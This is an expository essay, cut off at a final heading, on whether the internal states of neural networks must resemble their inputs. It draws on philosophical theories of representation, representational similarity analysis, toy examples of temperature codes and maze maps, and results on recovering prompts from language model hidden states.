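# Whether the internal states of learned systems must resemble their inputs

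## What internal states are, and what resembling an input could mean

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples. Between the input (a photograph, a passage of text) and the output (a label, the next word), a network computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers routinely call these numbers representations, and say that one pattern of them represents a dog and another a city. Philosophers have argued for much longer about what it takes for something inside a brain or a machine to represent something outside it. One old proposal is that the inner thing has to resemble the outer one, while a rival proposal requires only that it respond to the outer one in the right way.

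The word "representation" has a weak and a strong sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. In engineering, according to Landau and Keren (2026) in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, it means any encoding of data inside a model that the model can use in a computation. Philosophers usually require more, because things often correlate without one standing for the other. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that on the most permissive usage, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for any measured condition of a system, whether or not it qualifies as a representation. The neutral term is useful because calling every pattern of activity a representation from the start would assume a conclusion that needs an argument.

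### From an input to an activation vector

An image reaches the first layer of a network as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own trained weights and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of all the units, listed in order, form the layer's activation vector. The next layer does the same to that vector.

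Suppose a layer has two units, with weights (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and its input is a strip of three pixels. A strip with brightnesses (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) produces the activation vector (0.8, 0), while a uniformly grey strip and a uniformly white one both produce (0, 0). The layer keeps the location of the drop in brightness and discards the strip's overall brightness. Landau and Keren write that in real image classifiers, early layers may come to work as edge detectors, while later layers become sensitive to parts of objects and to larger structures in the scene.

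Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a survey of research on the insides of networks. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a learned vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds two things to the vector at each position in the text. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position by itself. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

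$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its contribution. Unrolling the formula shows that the vector at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added since. The embedding therefore stays in the sum all the way up, although later terms may outweigh it or cancel it. This makes it tempting to say that a transformer's states simply contain their input. But the embedding is itself a list of learned numbers, and nothing about it looks like the word "Paris", let alone like Paris.

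### What a state might resemble

Suppose that a layer of an image classifier shows a distinctive pattern whenever the network receives a photograph of a dog. It isn't obvious what, if anything, the pattern should resemble. Landau and Keren note that the causal path from a dog to a brain state includes many points, such as the reflected light and the image on the retina. A network's path runs through a camera and ends in an array of pixels. Philosophers call the end of such a path nearest the internal state proximal and the far end distal. Martínez (2025) writes in *Mental Representation* that one widely agreed constraint on a theory of representation is that contents can be distal. For example, activity in a visual area of the brain should be able to represent the yellowness of a cab, and not merely the activity of the area before it.

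Resembling an image's pixels is different from resembling the dog it shows. Two photographs of the same dog, taken at noon and at dusk, can differ in nearly every pixel, while a photograph of a mop on the same lawn may share most of its pixels with one of them. If a system's internal states resembled its raw inputs, the states for the mop and that photograph of the dog would be more alike than the states for the two photographs of the dog.

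Another candidate is the statistics of the training data, meaning how often things occur together across all the examples. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, the states for dogs and for grass may end up close together because of the mix of photographs, which has little to do with dogs themselves. This candidate matters even more in language models. A token enters the model as a position in a vocabulary list, and entry 4,312 is no more like entry 4,313 than like any other, so the raw input offers little to resemble beyond the order of the tokens. The remaining candidates are the world the text describes and the patterns in the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models represent causal information about real entities or only the syntactic and distributional properties of words. Landau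 and Keren raise a related doubt about separately trained networks whose states are organised similarly. These networks may be approaching the structure of reality, or they may only share a statistical model of their data. The two are hard to distinguish because text inherits some of its structure from the world. If people tend to mention neighbouring towns together, a network that had learned only which names co-occur would still have learned something about where the towns are.

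### Vehicle, content and the trouble with "feature"

Resemblance here would be a relation between two things, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing. The content is what the representation is about, or what it represents as being the case. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the layout of the streets is content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan says that a state has content if there is a condition under which it represents things accurately. It is the vehicle that has causal effects in the system.

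If a state can be accurate, it can also be inaccurate. A state misrepresents something when it represents it as being a way it is not, as when someone takes a white wall under a red lamp for a red wall. Explaining how such errors are possible is a demanding test for any theory of representation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for an object on the right. It's natural to say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet its states depend on the scene just as reliably as anyone else's. A theory based only on statistical dependence would therefore not count them as errors. Some further fact has to determine what the states are supposed to be about, and the main philosophical positions differ on what that fact is.

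Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside networks, tend to use the word "feature" both for something in the input and for something inside the network. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that "features are connected by weights", where features are parts of the network, but they also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where features are parts of the picture. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties such as the colour red, and occasionally for directions in the space of activation vectors.

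Later work has no agreed definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, whereas *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Even inside the network, the word can refer to different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions, nodes in a circuit, and the elements of a dictionary that a second network learns in order to break activation vectors into parts.

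Someone who says that a network "has a dog feature" gives the vehicle and the content the same name, which makes the two seem to resemble each other before anyone has compared them. Williams and colleagues recommend splitting the discussion of features into separate inquiries about which contents a network represents and which of its parts are the vehicles.

### Three codes for temperature

A small example shows the different things people mean by resemblance. Suppose the air can have four equally likely temperatures, and three devices each go into a state that depends on the temperature.

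| Temperature | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | Information carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury column (height) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Scrambled code | 7 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

*First-order resemblance* means sharing a property with the thing represented, as a red patch shares its colour with a tomato. None of the three codes has this resemblance, because none of them is hot. The mercury in a real thermometer warms up with the air, but its height represents the temperature, and a pencil mark at the same height on cold paper would represent it equally well.

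A state *carries information* about something when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the thing. With four equally likely temperatures, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing either the height of the column or the number in the scrambled code is enough to identify the temperature, so each carries 2 bits. The switch only narrows the temperature to two possibilities, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit.

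*Structural resemblance* requires a mapping under which relations among the internal states preserve relations among the things represented. Here the relation is distance, and the standard way to display distances is a similarity matrix, a table of how alike a system's internal states are for every pair of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, fill the table with dissimilarities, so a larger number means a less similar pair. The table has one row and one column for each input, is symmetric, and has zeros on its diagonal because each state is at zero distance from itself. The distance between single numbers can be measured as the difference between them. For activation vectors, a common choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

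The matrix for the mercury column is:

| | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10°** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **20°** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **30°** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **40°** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

And for the scrambled code:

| | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10°** | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| **20°** | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| **30°** | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| **40°** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Multiplying every entry in the column's matrix by ten gives the differences between the temperatures. No multiplier does this for the scrambled code's matrix. Its states for 20° and 30° are 8 apart, but its states for 10° and 40° are only 3 apart.

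The correlation between the six distances in each code and the six temperature differences is 1 for the column, −0.76 for the scrambled code, and 0.63 for the switch, which carries half as much information as the scrambled code. So a state can carry all the information about its cause and still get the relations badly wrong, while one that has lost half the information can keep them roughly right.

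The same comparison can be made between two systems, not only between a system and the world. *Representational geometry* explains that to compare activity patterns directly, researchers would have to decide which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, but they can compare the matrices without doing so. Nili and colleagues note that a matrix can come from a hidden layer of a neural network as well as from a brain scan.

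Structural resemblance is only interesting if someone could have picked out the relevant relations beforehand. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley shows how easily it can be had otherwise. A scrambled code that assigns 7, 1, 9 and 4 to successive temperatures preserves their order if we simply declare that 7 comes first, then 1, then 9, then 4. Maley therefore admits only natural relations, such as greater and less among magnitudes. Ordinary devices also use codes that lack such a relation. In Maley's account, a digital thermometer displays different patterns of digits for 14° and 15°, and neither pattern is greater than the other.

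### Three readings of "must"

The claim that internal states must resemble their inputs might be about the concept of representation, namely that a state must resemble something to represent it. If that is true, and the resemblance has to be structural, then the scrambled code does not represent temperature, however well a device works with it. If it is false, some other account has to explain what determines a state's content and when the state is in error.

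A different claim is that learning forces resemblance in any network that does its task well, even if representation doesn't require it. Whether it does would depend largely on the task. If a device only has to look up a stored response for each temperature, the scrambled code works as well as the column. But the column is better for finding the temperature midway between 10° and 30°, because averaging the heights 1 and 3 gives 2, the correct state for 20°, while averaging 7 and 9 in the scrambled code gives 8, which doesn't represent any temperature.

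The last reading concerns whether the techniques researchers use to interpret networks presuppose resemblance. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activation vectors. An attribution score measures how much one part of an input contributed to an output or to the activity of an internal unit. In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal state directly and observes the effect on the system's behaviour.

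A probe can build in an assumption about structure. Many probes are linear, which for a single number amounts to fitting a straight line. The best line from column height to temperature recovers every temperature exactly. The best line from the switch accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in temperature, and the best line from the scrambled code accounts for about 0.1 per cent, although a lookup table with four entries would recover every temperature from that code. A researcher with only a linear probe would conclude that the scrambled code holds almost no information about temperature. Interventions don't depend on how the states are laid out. If a heater runs when the code is at 7 and stops when someone forces the code to 9, the device uses that state to control the heater, whatever the distances between its states.

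## The view that internal states copy their causes

The oldest explanation of how an internal state can be about an external thing is that the thing leaves a copy of itself in the perceiver. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle compares a sense to wax that takes on the mark of a signet ring "without the iron or gold". In his view, a sense likewise receives the form of a coloured or flavoured thing without the material it is made of.

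This is first-order resemblance, since the wax and the ring share a shape. The idea is appealing because it explains why a state is about one thing and not another. The impression matches the ring that made it. The idea also explains how anyone could learn about the world from a state inside them, because the design in the wax is the same as the design on the ring. It even partly explains error, since a smudged impression has a shape that the ring lacks.

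Aristotle, however, thought that a sense needs the right organisation as well as a likeness to what it perceives. A plant in warm air becomes warm like the air, but it doesn't perceive the heat. He thought this was because plants take in matter along with form, and lack the balance between opposite qualities that a sense organ has.

### Locke's copies and Berkeley's objection

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), kept the copy view only for some qualities. Our ideas of primary qualities, such as shape, motion and solidity, are "Resemblances of them, and their Patterns do really exist in the Bodies themselves". Our ideas of secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and warmth, "have no resemblance of them at all". Locke pointed out that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. The water can't be both, so at least one sensation is not a copy.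 The motion of particles in the water and the hands can explain both sensations. Locke thought shape was different because nothing feels square to one hand and round to the other.

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), answers that shape varies too, since the same thing looks different to the same eye from different places. He admits that this only shows that our senses don't tell us which shape is the true one. His more ambitious argument starts from the principle that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". If our ideas copy outside originals, either we can perceive those originals or we can't. If we can, Berkeley says, they are ideas themselves. If we can't, then a colour must resemble something invisible, and hardness something nobody can touch. He concludes that shape and motion, being ideas, cannot exist in a substance that doesn't perceive.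 Since philosophers define matter as a substance that has shape and motion but doesn't perceive, he considers matter a contradiction.

Anyone who thinks we perceive tables, and not ideas of tables, can reject the first half of this dilemma. That half also has little force against physical states, which exist whether or not anyone perceives them. But the second half includes a fair requirement, that anyone who claims a likeness should be able to name a property both things have. It's hard to think of one that an activation vector shares with a dog.

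Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of both philosophers, accepted that bodies exist but denied that sensations resemble their qualities. A section of his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) is titled "None of our sensations resemble any of the qualities of bodies". For example, the feeling of pressing a hand against a table is nothing like the table's hardness, which is the firm cohesion of its parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* credits him with being the first to distinguish sensation, which has no object beyond itself, from perception, which has one.

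Reid supported the objection with a thought experiment about a blind man who has to work out what primary qualities are like from sensations alone. The man couldn't do it, because his sensations don't resemble those qualities. Ryan Nichols objects that Reid ignored a richer case of touch, which Condillac had described in 1754. Grandi replies that Condillac's case succeeds only by bringing resemblance back in, more or less covertly. If Grandi is right, and we do know the shapes of things, something other than resemblance must connect our sensations to those shapes.

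### Signs instead of images

The physiologist Johannes Müller gave the objection an experimental basis. His doctrine of specific nerve energies holds that each sensory nerve yields its own kind of sensation, whatever stimulates it. Isaac (2019), in *Realism without tears I*, describes its basic idea as the claim that we directly sense the activity of our nerves, not qualities outside the body. Helmholtz lists some of the evidence in his 1878 speech *The Facts of Perception*. Light, an electric current through the eye, a blow to the eyeball, and strain from quick eye movements all excite the optic nerve and produce sensations of light. Conversely, the same vibrations that produce sensations of light in the eye feel warm on the skin.

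The blow to the eye doesn't settle the question by itself, because a defender of copies could call the flash a false copy. Isaac also reports that the psychologist J. J. Gibson thought Müller had relied too much on an atypical case. The example of light and warmth is harder to explain away because the eye and skin are healthy. They respond to the same vibrations with sensations that, according to Helmholtz, cannot be compared at all, so it is hard to see how both could be copies. In colour vision, physically different mixtures of light can also look the same. Red mixed with green-blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine.

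Helmholtz concluded that sensations are "signs, not images". A painting should share colours with its subject, but a sign need not be similar to what it stands for in any way. The only requirement is that the same object, under the same conditions, always produces the same sign. If $f(x)$ is the sign that a cause $x$ produces under fixed conditions, then

$$f(x) \neq f(y) \implies x \neq y$$

Different signs therefore always indicate different causes, but one sign can have several causes, as white does.

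Helmholtz held that signs like these can still reveal regularities. If a kind of berry forms red pigment and sugar at the same time as it ripens, we will always find redness and sweetness together, even if neither sensation resembles anything in the berry. The signs can also differ from person to person. *Helmholtz on Perceptual Properties* (Tracz, 2018) quotes a passage about cinnabar, a mineral that looks red to most people and black or dark to those who can't see red. Helmholtz held that neither sensation is more correct than the other. Such signs preserve a pattern among their causes, which already points towards structural resemblance.

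### Goodman's objections and a third term

Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), argued on logical grounds against explaining representation as resemblance. Everything resembles itself as much as anything can, but things rarely represent themselves. Resemblance is also mutual, whereas a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington even though "the Duke doesn't represent the painting". Two cars from the same assembly line are very alike, but neither is a picture of the other.

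These points refute the theory that A represents B whenever A resembles B. They don't refute the theory that A represents B *to* a system that interprets A, either by having thoughts about B or by changing how it is disposed to behave towards B. On this second theory, a chart represents rocks to a sailor who uses it to steer around them, but the rocks don't represent the chart, because nobody uses them to learn about it. Likewise, one new car doesn't normally represent the next, because people don't normally use one to learn about the other.

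The reply works, but it gives resemblance a smaller role. The interpreter's behaviour determines which thing the vehicle is about, and the likeness determines only how the vehicle represents that thing as being. Adding an interpreter doesn't answer Müller either, because an interpreter can turn a likeness into a representation only if there is a likeness, and brain tissue doesn't turn red when someone looks at a tomato.

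### Maps on the cortex

Some brain areas resemble what they represent, somewhat as Aristotle's wax keeps the shape of the ring pressed into it. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes how neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the cortex preserves some of the scene's spatial layout. The region that responds to touch likewise preserves some of the layout of the body. Both maps distort the layout. In the auditory cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring sound frequencies, so the map represents pitch by position and preserves only the order of the frequencies.

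But neuroscientists don't require a map to call something a representation. As a contrasting example, Poldrack gives the place cells of the hippocampus, each of which fires most strongly when an animal is in a particular location. Place cells that are close together need not respond to locations that are close together, but most neuroscientists are comfortable saying that the cells represent places.

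Some artificial networks have maps because engineers build them in. Each unit in a convolutional layer, a common component of image classifiers, takes a weighted average of some of the units before it, usually a small patch, so the early layers keep the rough layout of the picture. However, this layout does not affect the computation. If someone shuffled the units in memory and moved every connection along with them, the network would give the same outputs.

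### Recovering a prompt from a language model's states

A state might preserve all the information in its input without visibly resembling it, and researchers can test this in language models. The two-unit layer in the previous section gave the output (0, 0) for both a grey strip and a white one, so one might expect language models to lose a lot of information too.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that such collisions almost surely don't happen to the prompts of decoder-only transformers. This is the standard design for language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final vector at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta_T$ after $T$ training steps. With probability one,

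$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

Here, no two prompts produce the same internal state. This is the converse of Helmholtz's condition, which allows several causes to produce the same sign.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. Every component must be real-analytic, which means a power series describes it near each point. The initial parameters must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

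The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. A single setting of the parameters that gives the prompts different final states rules out the first possibility. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for instance, an attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to that token. A randomly initialised model therefore almost surely gives the two prompts different final states. Training preserves this because a gradient step can't map a region of parameter space that has volume to one that has none. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

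The grey and white strips show why the assumptions matter. If a unit's weights add up to $S$, a grey strip of brightness 0.5 gives $0.5S$ and a white strip of brightness 1 gives $S$. These are equal only if $S$ is zero. The hand-picked weights in the example met that condition, but random weights meet it with probability zero. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, however, the outputs are also equal whenever $S$ is negative. The theorem doesn't cover that function because it has a kink. It also doesn't cover models with weights rounded to save memory, or models deliberately given the same embedding for two tokens.

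Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states for about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer, using a collision threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through the layers. The researchers also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights of several models didn't produce any either.

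Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model itself and the states at every position of one layer. It runs candidate tokens for the first position through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On 100 such prompts, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds for a search in random order. In principle the last state alone determines the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

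Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the same model. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding until it produces nearly the right state, then looks for a real token near that embedding. It recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly when it checked up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 per cent with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. SIPIT did better, recovering all 100 prompts in a shared set and running far faster. Most of the new method's failures involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings are close to many others. It recovered names and digits much more reliably.

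Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise", which is a fair warning about privacy but doesn't show that the states copy the prompt. Both methods run guesses through the model and compare the resulting states with the observed ones. They never compare a state with a word, so they only need different prompts to produce different states. The scrambled temperature code met the same condition without preserving the distances between temperatures. Anyone could relabel a model's states one for one in the same way and still recover every prompt with the relabelling key. Recoverability means that a failed probe can't be due to missing information, but it doesn't settle what a successful probe shows.

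The theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random, so a unique state for every prompt is not evidence that the model has learned anything about the world. The algorithms recover only the text. A model that receives the sentence "It is raining in Paris" goes into the same states whether the writer saw the rain or made it up, much as a lamp and a blow to the eye can both cause a sensation of light by stimulating the optic nerve.

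## The view that relations among states mirror relations in the world

Most philosophers who now explain representation by resemblance expect relations among a brain's states to match relations among things in the world, as distances between dots on a map match distances between towns. They don't expect anything in the brain to be red or square. Recovering a prompt from a language model's states, by contrast, doesn't depend on the relations among those states.

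### The definition, and a small maze

Take a set of internal states $V$ with a relation $R$ among them, and a set of things in the world $W$ with a relation $S$. A structural correspondence is a function $f$ that assigns something in $W$ to every state in $V$, leaves nothing in $W$ out, and satisfies

$$v\,R\,v' \iff f(v)\,S\,f(v')$$

for every pair of states $v$ and $v'$. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the definition in this form, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea. If $f$ never assigns the same thing to two states, it is an isomorphism. Looser correspondences, in which several states can share a target, usually go by the name of homomorphism.

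Suppose a maze has five junctions, with a rat at junction 1 and food at junction 5. Passages join 1 to 2, 2 to 5, 1 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 5, so the short way to the food runs through 2 and the long way through 3 and 4. The rat has five brain cells, numbered 1 to 5, and each fires when the rat is at the junction with the same number. Some pairs of cells excite each other. When the rat plans a route, activity spreads from cell 1 along these links, and the rat follows whichever path reaches cell 5 in the fewest steps. Here $R$ is "excite each other" and $S$ is "have a passage between them". Five cells make ten pairs, and the table compares four possible sets of links with the maze.

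| Map | Links among cells | Pairs that agree with the maze | Planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1–2, 2–5, 1–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 10 | 1–2–5 |
| Sparse | 1–2, 2–5 | 7 | 1–2–5 |
| With a gap | 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 9 | 1–3–4–5 |
| Rewired | 1–2, 2–4, 1–3, 3–5, 4–5 | 6 | 1–3–5 |

Only the full map satisfies the two-way definition. *Neural Representations Unobserved* (Facchin, 2024) uses a weaker definition from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, which pairs only some of the parts and requires only that $v\,R\,v'$ imply $f(v)\,S\,f(v')$. Whatever the map shows must be in the maze, but the map can leave things out, so the sparse map and the map with a gap both pass. The rewired map fails because it shows passages from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5 that the maze doesn't have.

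Resemblance can also be a matter of degree. Counting the pairs that agree is a crude way to measure it, as the table shows. The map with a gap agrees on nine pairs and the sparse map on only seven, but the rat takes the short way only when it uses the sparse map. A useful measure would have to give more weight to the relations that matter for the task.

When the relation is distance, a common weaker version of the view requires only that the states preserve the order of the distances. For example, a device might use the states 1, 4, 9 and 16 for temperatures of 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°. The states are unevenly spaced, but a larger difference in temperature always goes with a larger distance between states.

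### Where the idea came from

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman popularized the idea in 1970 as *second-order isomorphism*. They asked people to judge how similar US states are in shape, sometimes from outlines and sometimes from names alone, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. They were looking for a match between the relations among shapes and the relations among their representations, whereas a first-order isomorphism would pair each shape with an internal state that resembled it. On this view, a person's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like their representation of a rectangle than their representation of a flash of green light. The experiment only compared judgements with other judgements, so it couldn't reveal the internal states behind them. Researchers later used similarity matrices to extend the comparison to measured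 brain activity.

In 1991, Chris Swoyer emphasised that such a match allows what he called surrogative reasoning, in which someone works out a conclusion about the surrogate and applies it to the thing it stands for. For example, one can find a path through the maze without walking it by finding a path through the links among the rat's cells.

In Robert Cummins's 1989 account, a computer's transitions between states mirror changes in the world. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* illustrates this with a shop. A computer takes the number of items sold as input, combines it with a state that stands for the stock, and moves to a state that stands for what is left. This transition mirrors the change in the stock room, though the states themselves can be arbitrary strings of digits. In 2004, O'Brien and Opie applied the idea to neural networks, where the relations among all the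 activity patterns a trained network can produce may mirror the relations among the things it classifies.

Facchin argues that philosophers use one name for different things. A structural map is a single object whose parts all exist at once. In a structural simulation, the matching states come one after another as a computation runs. A structural space consists of states, such as the possible heights of a mercury column, only one of which can occur at a time. In structural dynamics, the times at which a system changes state match the times at which its target changes.

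### Why the resemblance has to do some work

Goodman's two cars from the same assembly line resemble each other in structure as well as in colour, but neither represents the other. So defenders of the structural view add that a system has to *exploit* the resemblance. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, try to make this precise with James Woodward's theory of causation. On this theory, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. They let X be how closely the structure of a state matches its target, and Y be how well the system performs. If raising X raises Y and lowering X lowers Y, the resemblance is causally relevant to success. They expect this to hold only up to a point, because a map with too much detail takes too much effort to build and use, and a model that fits past data too closely predicts new data badly.

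One objection is that nobody can change a resemblance without changing one of the things that resemble each other. Perhaps the structure of the rat's map causes its success, and the map's resemblance to the maze plays no causal role of its own. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map's structure determines what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze.

The toy maze example supports them. Suppose an experimenter rewires the full map, replacing links 2–5 and 3–4 with 2–4 and 3–5. The rat now heads for junction 3, finds no passage to the food, and has to detour through 4. Then the experimenter moves the passages in the maze to match the new links. The rewired map now gives the shortest route, and the original map would send the rat the wrong way. You can predict the rat's success only if you know whether the map matches the maze.

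The rewiring also doesn't change where each cell fires. Cell 3 still fires at junction 3, so the cells carry as much information about the rat's position as before. Only the relations among the cells change, and performance changes with them. The same result in an experiment on a real animal or network would be good evidence that resemblance matters in addition to what each cell responds to.

Even if a resemblance between a system's internal states and the world helped cause the system's success, that wouldn't be enough to show that the states represent the world. A key opens a lock because its notches match the pins, and filing the key or replacing the pins spoils the match and stops the key from working, yet the key doesn't represent the lock.

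Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that processes inside the system, and not just the target, control how the state changes, which excludes the key. They compare two people crossing a city. One knows the way and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other follows satellite navigation, so what she does next depends on what happens in the device as well as on the street. Internal control lets the system use a state *offline*, when its target is far away, in the future or hypothetical. The system changes the state's structure, another component uses the result (to choose a route, for example), and the choice turns out well to the extent that the internal changes resemble what would happen outside. They don't confine structural representations to offline use, since satellite navigation helps people while they are walking.

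Shea's version of exploitation requires the relation among the states to make a difference to later processing or to behaviour. The toy rat meets this requirement because activity spreads along the links. If the rat only looked up a stored response for whichever cell was firing, changing every link would not affect its behaviour.

Artiga suggests a practical test for whether a system exploits a correspondence between relations among its states and relations in the world. If strengthening the correspondence makes success more likely, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is some evidence that the system exploits it. The layout of the visual cortex might fail this test. If the layout exists only because short connections use less energy, then moving the cells while keeping their connections would do no harm, just as shuffling the units of a convolutional layer does none if their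 connections are kept. Artiga makes the same point about artificial neural networks. Several philosophers have argued that these networks mirror their domains and are also very useful, but they would still have to show that weakening only the correspondence makes a network perform worse.

### Place cells and planned routes

The toy rat is a simplified version of the favourite example among proponents of the structural view, the place cells of the hippocampus. The relevant relation among these cells is co-activation, since their positions in the brain don't mirror the layout of the room. As Artiga explains, cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so patterns of activation among cells correspond to patterns of distance among places.

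Rats seem to use this pattern when they aren't moving. Before a rat runs along a track, the cells that will fire during the run sometimes fire in the same order, which neuroscientists call forward preplay. After the run, the sequence can recur in reverse. The rat isn't visiting those places during preplay, so its surroundings can't be triggering the cells one by one. Some internal process must carry the activity from each cell to the next, and the cells' tendency to activate one another is the natural candidate. If that tendency mirrors which places are close together, the sequence traces a path the rat could take.

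Shea proposes that rats choose the shortest route by choosing the shortest sequence of firing. This would satisfy the conditions above, because the relation would match distances in the world, a component would respond to it, and the rat's choice would depend on it while the places were out of reach.

However, the proposal goes beyond what the recordings show. Artiga introduces it as a supposition, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski only imagine an experiment to test it, in which researchers would distort the co-activation pattern by a known amount in a maze the rat had already learned, then measure how often the rat found food. They predict that performance would fall in proportion to the distortion. The toy maze suggests a less regular decline, since losing one link there did more damage than losing three others. Preplay is good evidence that activity follows the relation offline, but weaker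 evidence that the rat succeeds *because* the relation matches the maze.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that perception gives us knowledge of the structure of the physical world and not of its intrinsic nature. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that, unless we restrict which relations count, this tells us hardly anything except how many things there are. The proof is very short. Take any set $V$ with a relation $R$, and any set $W$ with the same number of members. Pair them off however you like with a function $f$, and define

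$$S = \{(f(v), f(v')) : v\,R\,v'\}$$

We chose $S$ so that $f(v)\,S\,f(v')$ holds exactly when $v\,R\,v'$ does. Five teacups therefore mirror the rat's five cells if we count two teacups as related when they are paired with cells that excite each other. The same construction works in the other direction, so any five cells in the rat's body mirror the maze. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of links among five things, and the pattern of the maze is always one of them.

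One response is to allow only natural relations, as Maley does for magnitudes. Facchin also sets aside "unnatural" mappings, because he doubts that brains could exploit them. Exploitation helps explain why natural relations deserve special treatment. When one cell excites another, this can affect what the rat does next, but membership of an arbitrarily defined set can't. In the maze, passages affect whether the rat gets to the food. So the rat's brain determines which $R$ is relevant, and its task determines which $S$ is. Once both are fixed, a match is no longer guaranteed, and only one of the 1,024 patterns fits the maze exactly.

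But this assumes that cell 1 goes with junction 1, cell 2 with junction 2, and so on. Without that assumption, much of Newman's problem returns. The rewired map, which sends the rat the wrong way, disagrees with the maze on four pairs. But if we assign cell 4 to junction 5 and cell 5 to junction 4, it agrees on all ten. Because the maze and the rewired map both form a ring of five, 10 of the 120 ways of assigning cells to junctions give a perfect match.

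This is a serious problem for anyone who wants resemblance alone to determine content. To say that the rewired map *misrepresents* the maze by showing a passage from 3 to 5 that doesn't exist, we need some independent reason to hold that cell 5 stands for the junction with the food. The likely reasons, that the cell fires there and that its activity guides the rat there, are facts about response and use.

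Requiring that the system exploit the relation also rules out less if the component that reads the states is very powerful. A component with a large enough stored table could respond to any relation among the cells, including one of Newman's arbitrary ones, but the table would then supply the information that the map was supposed to supply. A researcher's decoder can cause the same problem if it is flexible enough. The exploitation requirement therefore answers Newman's objection only when fairly simple machinery reads the relation and something besides structure ties the states to their targets.

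### Whether anyone has observed such structures in brains

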